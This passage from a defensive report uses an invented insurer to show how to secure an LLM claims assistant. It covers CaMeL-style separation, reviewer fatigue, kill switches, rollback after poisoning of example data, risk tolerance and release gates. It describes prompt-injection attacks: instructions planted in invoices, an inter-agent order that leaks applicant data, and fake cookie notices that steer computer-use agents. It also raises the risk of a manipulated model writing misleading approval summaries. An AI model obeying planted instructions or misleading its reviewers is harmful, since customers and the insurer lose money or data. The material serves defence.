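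Besides the permissions that limit what the assistant can do at all, a further safeguard limits what it can do after it has read untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six designs that apply this rule to some degree, all of which make the agent less flexible.

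In one design, a separate copy of the model reads each document. This copy has no tools and may answer only in a fixed format, such as a number or "yes" or "no". At the insurer, it could return an amount, a date and a type of damage from a list. A sentence such as "send me the other customers' records" can't get through a field that accepts only numbers. A planted instruction could still make the model return 480 euros for a repair that cost 320, but a dishonest garage could achieve the same by printing 480 on the invoice. This is ordinary insurance fraud, which the insurer's investigators already know. However, the assistant can no longer handle a letter that doesn't fit the fields, such as one from a customer whose garage billed two cars together, so staff have to take those claims.

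CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a design for agents that have to plan their own steps. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Text in an email can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted sources, and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy.

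CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy, but the insurer's customers may be attackers. The insurer would therefore have to treat the customer's email as untrusted text and base the program on its own standing instructions. Since most claims go through the same steps, engineers could write that program once.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured what such separation gains and costs when several agents work together. They took AgentDojo's simulated tasks and divided the tools among two to four specialised agents, with another agent giving them orders. They then tested five models without CaMeL, with CaMeL inside each agent, and with an extended version that also covers messages between agents. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9 per cent to 0.2 and then to 0.0. Two of the models show how much the averages conceal:

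| Model and measure | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Also between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: successful attacks | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1: ordinary tasks completed | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5: successful attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5: ordinary tasks completed | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

CaMeL considerably reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed, with no apparent security benefit in this test. However, the attacks came from a stored collection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed against the unprotected model. The reduction also depends on the type of task. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 87.5 per cent without CaMeL and 79.5 per cent with the extended version.

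Most of the lost usefulness came from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can fetch another document if it finds halfway through a task that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps included in its program.

The few attacks that still succeeded when each agent used CaMeL all exploited the same gap. In a demonstration, one agent fetched information on job applicants from a database. A second agent put a summary of it in an order to a third agent, which began "Send this summary to Julie". The third agent trusted the whole order, including an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The insurer would have the same gap if its assistant sent plain-language orders to a separate payment agent. The extended version closes the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels, although the current interpreter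 can miss some indirect dependencies between the two.

An attacker may also choose among the steps that the program allows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps, but a fake cookie notice could make an agent follow a branch of its plan that ended on a malicious website. If the insurer's program pays for broken windows automatically and sends everything else to staff, an attacker will try to make every claim look like one for a broken window.

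Results from other tests are less encouraging. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-4o, an older model, completed 83.7 per cent of ordinary tasks with AgentDojo's built-in defence. This fell to 62.5 per cent with an added policy that tracks where data came from, and to 33.2 per cent with a stricter policy on the flow of information. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two system-level controls, Progent and one modelled on CaMeL, and neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut usefulness by 64 to 75 per cent on three of four models. The researchers had adapted both controls to their own setting and limit their conclusion to those adaptations. An insurer that buys a product "based on CaMeL" therefore still has to test it.

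### When approval becomes routine

Many organisations rely on a person to approve risky actions. The objection is that people who approve hundreds of harmless requests stop reading them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

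Anthropic was comparing people with its own automated check, which it wanted to make the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A claims handler who is paying out the company's money may read more carefully. But reviewers in real projects show a similar pattern. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Approval rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest, and comments per review fell by 22 per cent. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The researchers can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable.

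When an AI agent asks for permission to act, the user may not be able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

One solution is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. Those figures are illustrative, but the insurer can calculate its own reviewers' workload. Approving all 500 claims at a minute each would take more than eight hours a day. Approving only the 20 that involve a new bank account or an unusual amount, at five minutes each, would take an hour and forty minutes.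 Microsoft likewise argues in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

It also helps to ask reviewers better questions. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of its agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch an attack, since they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach. At the insurer, "Pay 480 euros to an account added yesterday" would be more useful than a tool name and a claim number. Ordinary software should write that line, because a manipulated model could write a falsely reassuring one. The Singapore Consensus mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks on reviewers.

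Anthropic's automated check, which is not subject to fatigue, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After improvements, its miss rate on attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12 to 7 per cent. It still makes mistakes, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Whichever mixture the insurer chooses, it should measure whether approval still works. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that scrutiny can disappear long before a visible failure. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. The insurer could also add 20 faulty claims a month to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the handlers stop. If they stop 18 in January and 9 in June, the insurer shouldn't rely much on approval as a safeguard.

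### Noticing the failure and stopping the system

A log lets the insurer find out what the assistant did. It should record the same details that testers save for a successful attack, and who approved each action. In the survey that Help Net Security describes, 84 per cent of respondents claimed they could see how AI accesses their data and systems, but only 49 per cent could audit every action an agent took. A log is of little use if the assistant works under a shared account, because nobody can tell its actions from a colleague's. The assistant must not be able to edit the log. Because the log will contain customers' medical invoices, the governance team has to decide who may read it and how long the insurer keeps it.

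Alerts are meant to reveal a problem before a customer reports it. *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* (Leach, 2026) points out that ordinary monitoring, which checks whether a service is running, misses wrong decisions. Leach is chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and wrote the article with contributions from a vendor. An alert on unusual payments would catch some wrong decisions, but most of its alarms would be false. If 10 of 10,000 monthly claims are fraudulent, and the alert flags 80 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others, it will flag 8 fraudulent claims and about 100 honest ones. The people who check the alerts may soon treat them as the testers treated permission prompts. An alert on aggregate figures, such as the average payment per garage, produces fewer alarms and is more likely to catch an attacker who keeps each claim inconspicuous.

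After an alarm, somebody has to be able to stop the assistant. Several security chiefs told Leach that when they tested their off switches, some AI services didn't stop at once and needed a series of isolation steps. Access keys are one possible reason. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* explains that an agent's key may stay valid for hours after someone withdraws the permission behind it. If the insurer's payment key keeps working for four hours, the assistant can handle another 250 claims and pay out as much as the daily limit allows.

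The insurer needs more than one switch for stopping the assistant's work. Stopping payments while the assistant continues to sort claims causes far less disruption than stopping everything, so people will hesitate less. If the problem is a leak, they have to stop outgoing mail as well. The insurer can test the payment switch by pressing it, sending a test payment every minute, and noting when the last one goes through. It should also run the test on a Friday evening, when the one manager who may authorise a stop has gone home.

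### Returning to a version known to be clean

Rolling back an AI system means returning the model, its instructions, the data it draws on and the surrounding software to earlier versions that match. Instructions tuned for the new model, for example, may work badly with the old one. The insurer also can't return to a model that its supplier has withdrawn, so it should find out how long the supplier keeps old versions available.

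The most recent working copy is usually the best one to restore after an ordinary fault, but after an attack it may contain the attacker's changes. Suppose the insurer discovers that someone has been placing false claims in the store of settled claims that the assistant uses as examples. Last night's copy contains them too. If the first false claim entered the store 30 working days ago, the insurer has to restore a copy from before that day, and it won't have one if it keeps copies for only two weeks. Restoring the older copy removes 15,000 later claims from the examples, nearly all of them genuine, and the insurer has to check any that it wants to put back.

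Tests alone can't establish that a copy is clean, because they can easily miss a backdoor. The insurer has to know where the copy came from, when it was made, and that nobody has changed it since. Engineers can record a digital fingerprint of each file when they approve it and check the file against it later, provided the attacker couldn't alter the record. For a model that runs on the supplier's computers, the insurer has to rely on what the supplier tells it.

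A clean copy also has the same weaknesses, so if the engineers restore the assistant without closing the route the attacker used, the next prepared invoice will work too. A rollback also doesn't bring back stolen money or leaked records. Leach recommends separate targets for restoring the service and for restoring trust in its decisions, and doesn't regard a system as recovered until someone has validated its behaviour. At the insurer, the assistant could propose payments for claims handlers to approve on the first day after it is restored, provided enough handlers are available.

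### Fallbacks that fail with the system

While engineers repair the assistant, something else has to settle claims. How often this will happen depends on the services the assistant needs. Suppose it needs the supplier's model, the extraction program and the payment tool, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three work at the same time in:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.7%

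Each service is unavailable for about 9 hours a year, and the assistant for about 26. AWS re:Post's *Understanding application SLA*, a page for customers of Amazon's cloud business, gives the same result, and 99.0 per cent availability with ten services. It then gives the downtime with ten services as nearly 9 hours a year, but the correct figure is about 87.

A spare system raises availability, because the service stops only if both systems are down. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* gives the example of two systems that each work 99 per cent of the time. The chance that both are down at once is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, so together they reach 99.99 per cent availability.

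Both calculations assume that failures are independent, but the consequences differ when they are not. If three required services always failed at the same time, perhaps because they shared a data centre, the assistant would be available 99.9 per cent of the time, which is better than the calculated 99.7. But a spare that always fails at the same time as the main system does not improve availability. For example, if the insurer buys a fallback claims assistant from another company that uses the same supplier's language model, an outage at that supplier stops both assistants. The contracts may not mention the shared supplier, so somebody has to ask whose model each assistant uses. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* cautions that such calculations give only a rough order of magnitude. They also count a system as available even when its answers are wrong.

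A working fallback may not fix a particular failure. Brooker (2019) notes that when part of a system fails, it is often hard to tell which parts are still healthy. If the insurer's extraction program garbles invoices, engineers may blame the language model and switch to another supplier's, which will receive the same garbled text. Brooker also warns that redundancy adds little if it works only once. Claims handlers who work overtime as a fallback may cope with one outage but be too exhausted for another the following week.

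### Recovery targets and the backlog

Fallbacks and rollbacks have to meet two targets. Packt's *Recovery objectives* defines the recovery time objective as the longest an application can be unavailable before the business suffers significant harm, and the recovery point objective as the most data the organisation can tolerate losing. Organisations usually express the recovery point objective as a period of time. For example, if an organisation backs up its data once a night, a failure late in the afternoon loses most of a day's data.

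The insurer needs different recovery points for different data. It could lose a week of example claims without much harm, but losing even an hour of payment records would be serious because the assistant might pay the same claims again.

The recovery time objective covers less than many managers expect. In Ohio State University's recovery plan, it ends when the technical staff hand the system back, but the business still has to check the data and enter whatever people wrote on paper while the system was down. TechTarget's *Business impact analysis for business continuity* adds the time for this work to the recovery time and calls the sum the maximum tolerable downtime.

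At the insurer, the additional work consists mainly of the backlog. Suppose the assistant is out of service for two days, and staff handle 150 of the 500 claims that arrive each day. Each day leaves 350 claims undecided, so 700 are waiting when the assistant returns. From then on, the assistant handles 500 a day and staff continue to handle 150, while 500 new claims arrive. The backlog shrinks by 150 a day:

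700 ÷ (500 + 150 − 500) = 4.7

It therefore takes about five working days to clear, and the two-day outage affects the claims department for seven.

The calculation depends on staff keeping up their pace all week. If they return to their usual work as soon as the assistant is back in service, the backlog stays at 700 claims, because the assistant can only just handle the new ones. The assistant could perhaps work faster, but at an average of 120 euros per claim, it would reach the daily limit of 80,000 euros after about 667 claims. To process more, somebody would have to raise the limit just after a disruption, and an attacker might be hoping for that.

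The order of work also affects how long customers wait, though not how long the backlog takes to clear. If the assistant takes each day's new claims while staff work through the old ones, the last customers from the outage wait five working days. If both take the oldest claims first, nobody waits more than two.

### Choices that need all three

Security specialists can design the limits, alerts and switches, but the head of claims, as system owner, has to decide how long a customer can wait for 320 euros. Suppose the head of claims requires the backlog to be cleared within five working days of the assistant's return. That is just possible after a two-day outage at the supplier. But after a suspected poisoning, the specialists may need four days to find and check a clean copy. By then 1,400 claims would be waiting, and clearing them would take more than nine working days.

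The three parties then have several options. The insurer could train enough people to handle 250 claims a day, in which case the backlog would be 1,000 and would take four days to clear. The specialists could prepare a limited version of the assistant that works without the store of settled claims, if tests show it is accurate enough. Or the head of claims could accept a longer wait after this rare kind of failure. The specialists can estimate how well each option would work, and the head of claims knows what each would mean for customers and staff.

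The governance team checks that the fallback described in the plan actually exists. It asks for the names of the people who would settle claims by hand and checks whether they still have access to the payment system. It also checks whether temporary staff may lawfully read medical invoices, whether the overtime is allowed, and whether customers would still get the usual explanations and chance to appeal. Then it arranges a rehearsal of the fallback. Leach suggests an exercise that combines a silent model failure, a problem at a supplier and a decision to suspend the agent.

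The insurer could start by switching the assistant off for one day, with advance notice. Staff might process 90 claims instead of 150 because half of them have forgotten how to use the old forms. At that pace, a two-day outage would leave 820 claims waiting, and clearing them would take more than nine working days.

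## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

In the invented example, attack tests and a rehearsed shutdown give the insurer a list of weaknesses. Engineers can repair some of them, but somebody with authority has to decide whether the claims assistant may keep running with the rest. The risk that remains after safeguards are in place is called residual risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, points out that residual risk falls directly on users and other affected people, so a company that accepts it does so partly on their behalf.

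Teams that use language models have to decide whether they can accept some risk of prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no product can remove this risk entirely. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

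### From a finding to a decision

A technical finding such as "attachments can manipulate the assistant" isn't enough for anyone to accept or refuse the risk, because it doesn't specify who would lose what. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) recommends turning such concerns into scenarios that name the source of the trouble, the conditions that allow it, the assets affected and the resulting harm. For example, the vague "I'm worried about floods" can become a scenario people can analyse, in which a storm surge floods the data centre, damages the file servers and interrupts sales.

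The insurer's scenario might read: "A policyholder sends invoices with planted instructions. The model proposes payments, the payment tool makes them, and the insurer keeps losing money until someone stops the tool."

The next step is to consider likelihood and severity. On the specialists' figures, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The insurer should therefore assume that a determined attacker will get through, and base its decision on how much that attacker could take.

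The organisation then compares the possible loss with the loss it has said it can bear, and decides whether to fix the weakness, limit the damage, accept the risk or refuse to run the system in this form. NIST instead lists four options: accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid. Fixing the weakness and limiting the damage both count as mitigation, and refusing to run the system counts as avoidance. Transferring means sharing the loss with someone else, for instance by buying cyber insurance, but NIST notes that nobody can transfer a loss of customers' trust.

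The insurer records all this in a risk register, a list of known risks and the decisions about them. NIST's template has fields for the scenario, its likelihood and impact, the chosen response and its cost, the status, and a risk owner who is accountable for the entry. The shared record of harms can supply the scenarios. The register adds the estimates and the decision, so that managers can compare each risk with the company's other risks.

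### Stating the tolerance

NIST distinguishes between risk appetite and risk tolerance. Appetite is the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders are willing to take in pursuit of their aims. Tolerance applies that appetite to a particular case, preferably with a number. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025; ERM is enterprise risk management, or managing all an organisation's risks together) pairs the two in invented examples. In one, a retailer's appetite statement requires it to minimise disruption to its customer websites, and the matching tolerance allows outages of up to four hours for no more than 5 per cent of customers.

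A tolerance can also be conditional. In another example, a university accepts that students may lose up to 10 per cent of its laptops, but only if it bans sensitive data from them. The insurer could tolerate some payment fraud so that it can pay customers quickly, but set a much stricter limit for medical records.

Suppose an insurer's management decides that a single attack on automatic payments may cost at most 50,000 euros. NIST calculates exposure by multiplying the loss by its probability, so a possible loss of 90,000 euros with a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year gives an exposure of 9,000 euros a year. This risk still exceeds management's limit, because the limit applies to a single attack, which would cost the insurer 90,000 euros, and the exposure is an annual average.

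### The payment cap

The next invented figures assume a narrower version of the assistant. It now pays only a few simple kinds of claim automatically, such as broken windows, and claims handlers pay the rest. The payment tool caps automatic payments at 30,000 euros a day, and the insurer has usually noticed fraud after three days. An attacker could therefore take up to:

30,000 × 3 = 90,000 euros

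The loss exceeds the tolerance by 40,000. Nobody at the insurer could have done the whole comparison alone:

| Figure | Who supplies it | How they know |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 30,000 euros a day | Security specialists | They check the setting and confirm that the tool refuses the next payment |
| Three days to notice fraud | Finance department and fraud investigators | Past cases and exercises |
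| 20,000 euros a day for genuine claims | Claims department | Payment records |
| Tolerance of 50,000 euros per attack | Management, on the governance team's proposal | The loss the company is prepared to bear |

If the insurer lowered the cap to 20,000 euros a day, the amount genuine claims need, it could still lose 60,000 euros in three days. To stay within the tolerance, it would have to either lower the cap to about 16,600 euros and have staff pay the remaining claims by hand, or notice fraud sooner.

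| Daily cap | Time until payments stop | Largest loss | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 euros | 3 days | 90,000 euros | No |
| 20,000 euros | 3 days | 60,000 euros | No |
| 30,000 euros | 1 day | 30,000 euros | Yes |
| 25,000 euros | 2 days | 50,000 euros | Yes, with nothing to spare |

The last two rows work only if everyone defines a day the same way. If the cap resets at midnight, an attacker can take 30,000 euros at 11 p.m. and another 30,000 an hour later, so the cap should apply to any 24-hour period. If fraud starts on a Friday evening and nobody checks the payments until Monday, "one working day" is nearly three days, and the possible loss is 90,000 euros again. The time also has to be counted until the payments stop, which may be some hours after someone notices the fraud.

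The three-day figure is less certain than the cap, because it comes from frauds that somebody noticed. If a thief uses up the cap early in the day, complaints from honest customers may reveal the theft by the afternoon. A thief who takes only 1,000 euros a day could take 60,000 euros in 60 days without being noticed. The insurer therefore needs a second check for slow theft, such as a monthly audit of a sample of payments, and should record how long that check takes to find a small fraud.

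### What the sum leaves out

The calculation includes only stolen money. If the assistant wrongly refuses a genuine claim for 320 euros, the insurer pays out less and the customer is short 320 euros. Wrongful refusals need their own entry in the register, with a tolerance for how many customers are affected and how many days they wait.

The cap doesn't protect customers' data either, so the entry on leaked data needs a separate tolerance, in numbers of records rather than euros.

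An attack also causes secondary losses beyond the theft. NIST warns that leaving them out understates the risk and can lead to the wrong response. If investigators and overtime cost the insurer 15,000 euros, the loss under the option with a 25,000-euro cap and two days' detection rises from 50,000 to 65,000 euros. Management should specify whether its 50,000-euro limit includes these costs.

Finally, failures can happen together. In NIST's example, a company's risk register has separate entries for a website outage and a help desk outage, and may need a third for both at once. At the insurer, the daily fraud check might use the assistant's own log. If the log stops recording, the check finds nothing suspicious and the one-day figure no longer holds. After a storm, the people who normally notice odd payments may be busy with roof claims. And if the insurer runs a second assistant for travel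 claims on the same model, one attack may work on both assistants, and each has its own cap.

### Release gates and exceptions

A release gate is a checkpoint where a named person must compare the evidence with criteria set in advance before a system goes into use or wider use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) provides for an early "go/no-go decision" and a later one about whether deployment should proceed. Before deployment, the organisation should show that the residual risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely. It should also document the risks it can't measure and consider non-AI alternatives.

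For the invented assistant, the gate could require an attack test on the exact version the insurer wants to release, a successful test of the payment switch, and an exercise in which staff stop a planted fraud within 24 hours. The person at the gate may approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as paying only broken-window claims in the first month.

When a system misses a criterion but the business still has good reason to go ahead, a time-limited exception permits it to do so until a fixed date. Under the *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process* at GitLab, a software company, the team that owns the policy checks that the applicant has documented compensating controls, meaning other safeguards that make up for the missing one. GitLab logs the exception centrally, and any extension needs a new request and approval. Santa Clara University (2013) requires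 a review before each exception expires, to see whether the assumptions behind it still hold.

Suppose the insurer wants to launch in March, but its daily fraud check won't be ready until April. If payments are capped at 20,000 euros a day and fraud takes three days to detect, it could lose 60,000 euros, 10,000 more than its tolerance. Management might allow this for 30 days if claims handlers check every payment above 300 euros. The payment tool should store the end date and stop automatic payments then, because if the insurer relies on someone to remember the date, the exception may well stay in force for months longer.

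An accepted risk needs a record too. EU rules for financial firms, as reproduced on Advisera's *Article 3* page, require an inventory of accepted residual technology risks with a reason for each. The reason should be specific enough for someone to notice when it stops being true, such as "finance checks all automatic payments every morning, including weekends" rather than "low risk".

### What reopens a decision

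The insurer's decision rests on a particular system and particular figures. Several kinds of event can change them:

| Event | Invented example | What the insurer has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | Accuracy and attack success rate |
| New tool | Payments become instant | Whether the bank can still recall a fraudulent payment |
| New permission | The limit per claim rises to 1,000 euros | How few successful attacks it takes to use up the daily cap |
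| New data source | The assistant starts reading medical reports | The entry on leaked data |
| New user group | Brokers submit claims for their clients | How many policies one attacker can use |
| New attack | Researchers publish a trick that works on the same model | Whether the existing safeguards stop it |
| Incident | A real fraud goes unnoticed for four days | The time to detection in every calculation that uses it |

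If the insurer changes the assistant every month but reviews its risks only every December, a change made in January goes eleven months without review, and the average wait is five and a half months. In a column for SC Media, Michael Petrov, chief executive of Digital Edge Ventures, argues that an assessment that was accurate three months ago may no longer describe today's AI systems. He gives no figures, but the example supports his argument for any system that changes monthly.

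The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to financial firms, requires most of them to review their framework for managing technology risks at least once a year and also after major incidents or supervisory instructions, according to the text on Advisera's *Article 6* page. The insurer shouldn't wait for a major incident, though, because a supplier can change the model without causing one.

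A full review after every small change would be impractical, and people would soon stop reporting changes. A short first check can show whether a change affects any figure or assumption in the register. A new greeting in the assistant's emails probably doesn't, but a new model version does, so the specialists rerun the tests. If the results no longer meet the criteria, the decision goes back to management.

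Some changes happen unannounced, so NIST recommends measuring even accepted risks and using indicators that give a warning before a loss exceeds the tolerance. If the insurer has 24 hours to stop a fraud, it could reopen its decision to accept the risk when an exercise takes longer than 18 hours. David C expects attackers to need some practice, so a rise in failed tool calls may also reveal an attack before it works.

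According to Corporate Compliance Insights, many entries in the US government's vulnerability database will now come with less official context, after submissions in early 2026 rose by nearly a third from a year earlier. When a notice mentions the insurer's extraction program, the specialists may therefore have to work out for themselves whether the flaw matters, since a flaw with no severity rating may still be harmful.

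### Do risk scores mean anything?

Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Critics rightly say that this gives guesses a false precision. An almost certain but trivial event scores 5 (5 × 1), the same as a rare catastrophe (1 × 5). At the insurer, daily overpayments of a few euros could rank alongside a leak of every customer's medical invoices. A risk that scores 12 also isn't necessarily twice as bad as one that scores 6, because nobody has shown that a severity of 4 is twice as harmful as a severity of 2.

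NIST warns in its AI framework that measurements can oversimplify, that people can game them, and that they may miss differences between affected groups. In its guidance on enterprise risk, NIST prefers real quantities where data exist, and gives the example of a company with a roughly 38 per cent chance of losing 5 million dollars or more in a year. But a percentage can be just as misleading as a score. For example, an insurer that has used its assistant for four months cannot reliably tell whether a serious attack will happen once a year or once in ten years.

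A better answer to the critics is to use ranges and check whether the decision changes within them. Suppose several exercises with the 30,000-euro cap show that staff stop a planted fraud after 10 to 20 hours. The largest loss is 30,000 euros throughout that range, so a more exact time wouldn't change the decision. If the range is 20 to 30 hours, an attacker may be able to use the cap twice and take 60,000 euros, which gives the insurer good reason to pay for more exercises or a faster check. A more exact attack success rate wouldn't help with this choice, because the largest loss doesn't depend on it.

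Likelihood still matters. A loss of 50,000 euros every ten years is very different from one every month, and the insurer can't prioritize its risks without some idea of how often each will happen. Management could add an annual limit, say 100,000 euros, and reopen the decision after the first successful attack.

Scores are still useful for a first sorting of the 60 entries, as long as nobody adds them up or accepts a risk just because it scores 12 rather than 15. NIST also warns of overconfidence, groupthink and the tendency to overrate dangers that people have recently heard about. The specialists and fraud investigators should therefore write down their estimates separately before they meet. If one estimates "once a year" and the other "once a month", the reason for the difference will probably be more useful than the average.

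### When a gate becomes paperwork

Critics say that release gates produce forms rather than decisions. The launch date is already public, the reviewer knows that a refusal will be unpopular, and after 40 approvals in a row nobody reads the attachments. NIST says that the actions in its framework are not a checklist, but an organisation in a hurry can easily use them as one. Petrov makes the related point that a policy is not a control. A company may forbid staff to enter confidential information into public AI services without knowing whether they comply.

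The critics are right that a signature doesn't make a system safer, but a gate that the system can't pass without approval can. For example, the insurer's payment tool could accept orders only from versions of the assistant that have a current approval. Other versions could propose payments but not make them. An engineer can test this restriction in a few minutes.

The insurer should also review the gate's past decisions. Forty approvals with no refusals or conditions could mean that the teams prepare well, or that nobody checks. To find out, the governance team could submit a release with a deliberate error, such as an attack test from the previous model version, and see whether anyone notices. Outside checks also help. AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, explains that DORA requires firms to have their framework for technology risk independently audited on a regular basis and to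 act on the conclusions.

Having fewer gates may also make the remaining ones work better. Petrov compares an AI system that drafts marketing texts from public information with one that can change customer records. If both go through the same two-hour meeting, the people at the gate will have less attention left for the second.

### Robustness, usefulness and cost

Some safeguards make a system less useful. David C mentions a rule, taken from a social media discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A policyholder may not order the insurer to pay a claim, so under this rule the assistant couldn't pay claims after reading customers' emails. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

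The insurer can work out the drawbacks of each option, as in this example with invented figures. The average payment is 120 euros. Checking payments every day, including weekends, costs 3,000 euros a month in extra shifts. If the insurer instead caps payments at 25,000 euros a day and accepts that detecting a problem takes two days, it needs no extra shifts. However, genuine claims reach 28,000 euros on two busy days a month, and on each of those days about 25 customers have to wait until the next day. Without automatic payments, claims handlers have to approve about 167 payments a day. At three minutes each, that takes more than eight hours, and the handlers may get careless.

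The specialists might well prefer to end automatic payments, because that removes the attack they worry about most. The head of claims might prefer the lower cap, because the extra shifts would come out of the claims budget. Either choice could be reasonable, but neither the specialists nor the head of claims should decide alone. NIST wants organisations to resolve such trade-offs openly, give their reasons, and consult a broad set of interested parties before they deploy a system. It also holds executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk.

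After hearing from the specialists and finance, the head of claims could reasonably choose between options that stay within the tolerance. Only management should be able to change the tolerance. The customers who would wait, or whose data could leak, won't be at that meeting, so the governance team should present their complaints and, ideally, ask some of them what they would prefer. Many might gladly wait a day for 120 euros if it made a leak of their medical invoices less likely, although the payment cap wouldn't reduce that risk.

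If management still wants the 30,000-euro cap, three-day detection and no extra staff, it has to raise the tolerance to at least 90,000 euros and record its reasons in the register.

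## Who is responsible for what, inside the organisation and at its suppliers

People have to keep to the tolerance that management chooses. At the invented insurer, an engineer sets the daily cap on automatic payments, the head of claims is accountable for the losses if fraud exceeds the tolerance, and an internal auditor checks that the payment tool blocks further payments once the cap is reached. Doing the work, being accountable for the result and checking it independently are different jobs, and a company that confuses them may not notice until something has gone wrong.

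Being accountable for a result means having to explain what happened and having the authority to change it. A head of claims who can't order weekend checks or switch the assistant off can be blamed for a failure but isn't accountable in this sense. An independent check must be done by someone who didn't do the work and doesn't gain from a good result. An engineer who tests their own payment cap will probably try the case they programmed for, such as one payment too many at noon, and overlook payments just after midnight.

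### The three lines model

A common way to organise these jobs is the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional body. According to its *Statements of Position* page, the IIA published a revised version on 8 July 2026. Norman Marks quotes the revised version's definitions in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. The first line is management, which owns and manages risks and is responsible for designing and operating processes and controls. The second line provides specialised expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance that all this works.

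At the insurer, the head of claims, the claims handlers and the developers are in the first line, and the governance team is in the second. Both lines are part of management, as *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) explains, whereas internal audit is accountable to the board. This lets auditors raise problems without undue influence, according to Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. If the insurer's auditors worked for the head of claims, they would have to criticise the person who decides their promotions.

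Auditors may give advice, but they must not take over management's decisions. An auditor who designs the monthly test of the payment switch can't give an independent opinion on that test a year later. The IIA recognises that a chief auditor may take on second-line duties, provided safeguards protect the auditors' independence.

Security is hard to assign to a single line of this model. The insurer's specialists run the mail filter and watch the logs, which is first-line work. They also review what the developers build and point out flaws, which is second-line work. Marks finds that information security meets the definitions of both lines. The 2013 version of the model listed security among its examples of second-line functions, but the 2026 version has no examples.

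Someone also has to challenge the specialists, which is difficult in practice. Kovrr's *The Second Line Cannot Challenge What It Cannot Evaluate* (2026) compares them with the teams that build financial models at banks. A bank's independent reviewers can recalculate a model's output and disagree with it on technical grounds. In cybersecurity, nearly all the expertise is in the first line, so the risk function collects evidence it can't judge. Kovrr is a vendor writing on its own blog, but the description fits the compliance officer who can't tell whether attachments can manipulate the assistant.

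A large company can split its security department between operating safeguards and assessing them, but an insurer with four specialists can't. It could hire one technically trained person for the governance team, or pay outsiders to test the safeguards that its own specialists run. Outsiders are probably better for the mail filter and the payment switch, which need a thorough test a few times a year, while the technical hire is probably better for questions that come up every week.

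Marks doubts that the model is still worth much, because he can't see which board decision it would change. His criticism is fair if a company only sorts its departments into lines. The model is more useful when the insurer applies it to a single safeguard and asks whether the same person operates and judges it.

Staff in the different lines also have to talk to each other. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026) recommends "integrated assurance", in which audit, risk management and compliance coordinate their reviews and reports. It cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells software for this work. Sixty per cent said their organisations hadn't started or were at an early stage, and only 9 per cent described a mature effort.

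### One name for each task

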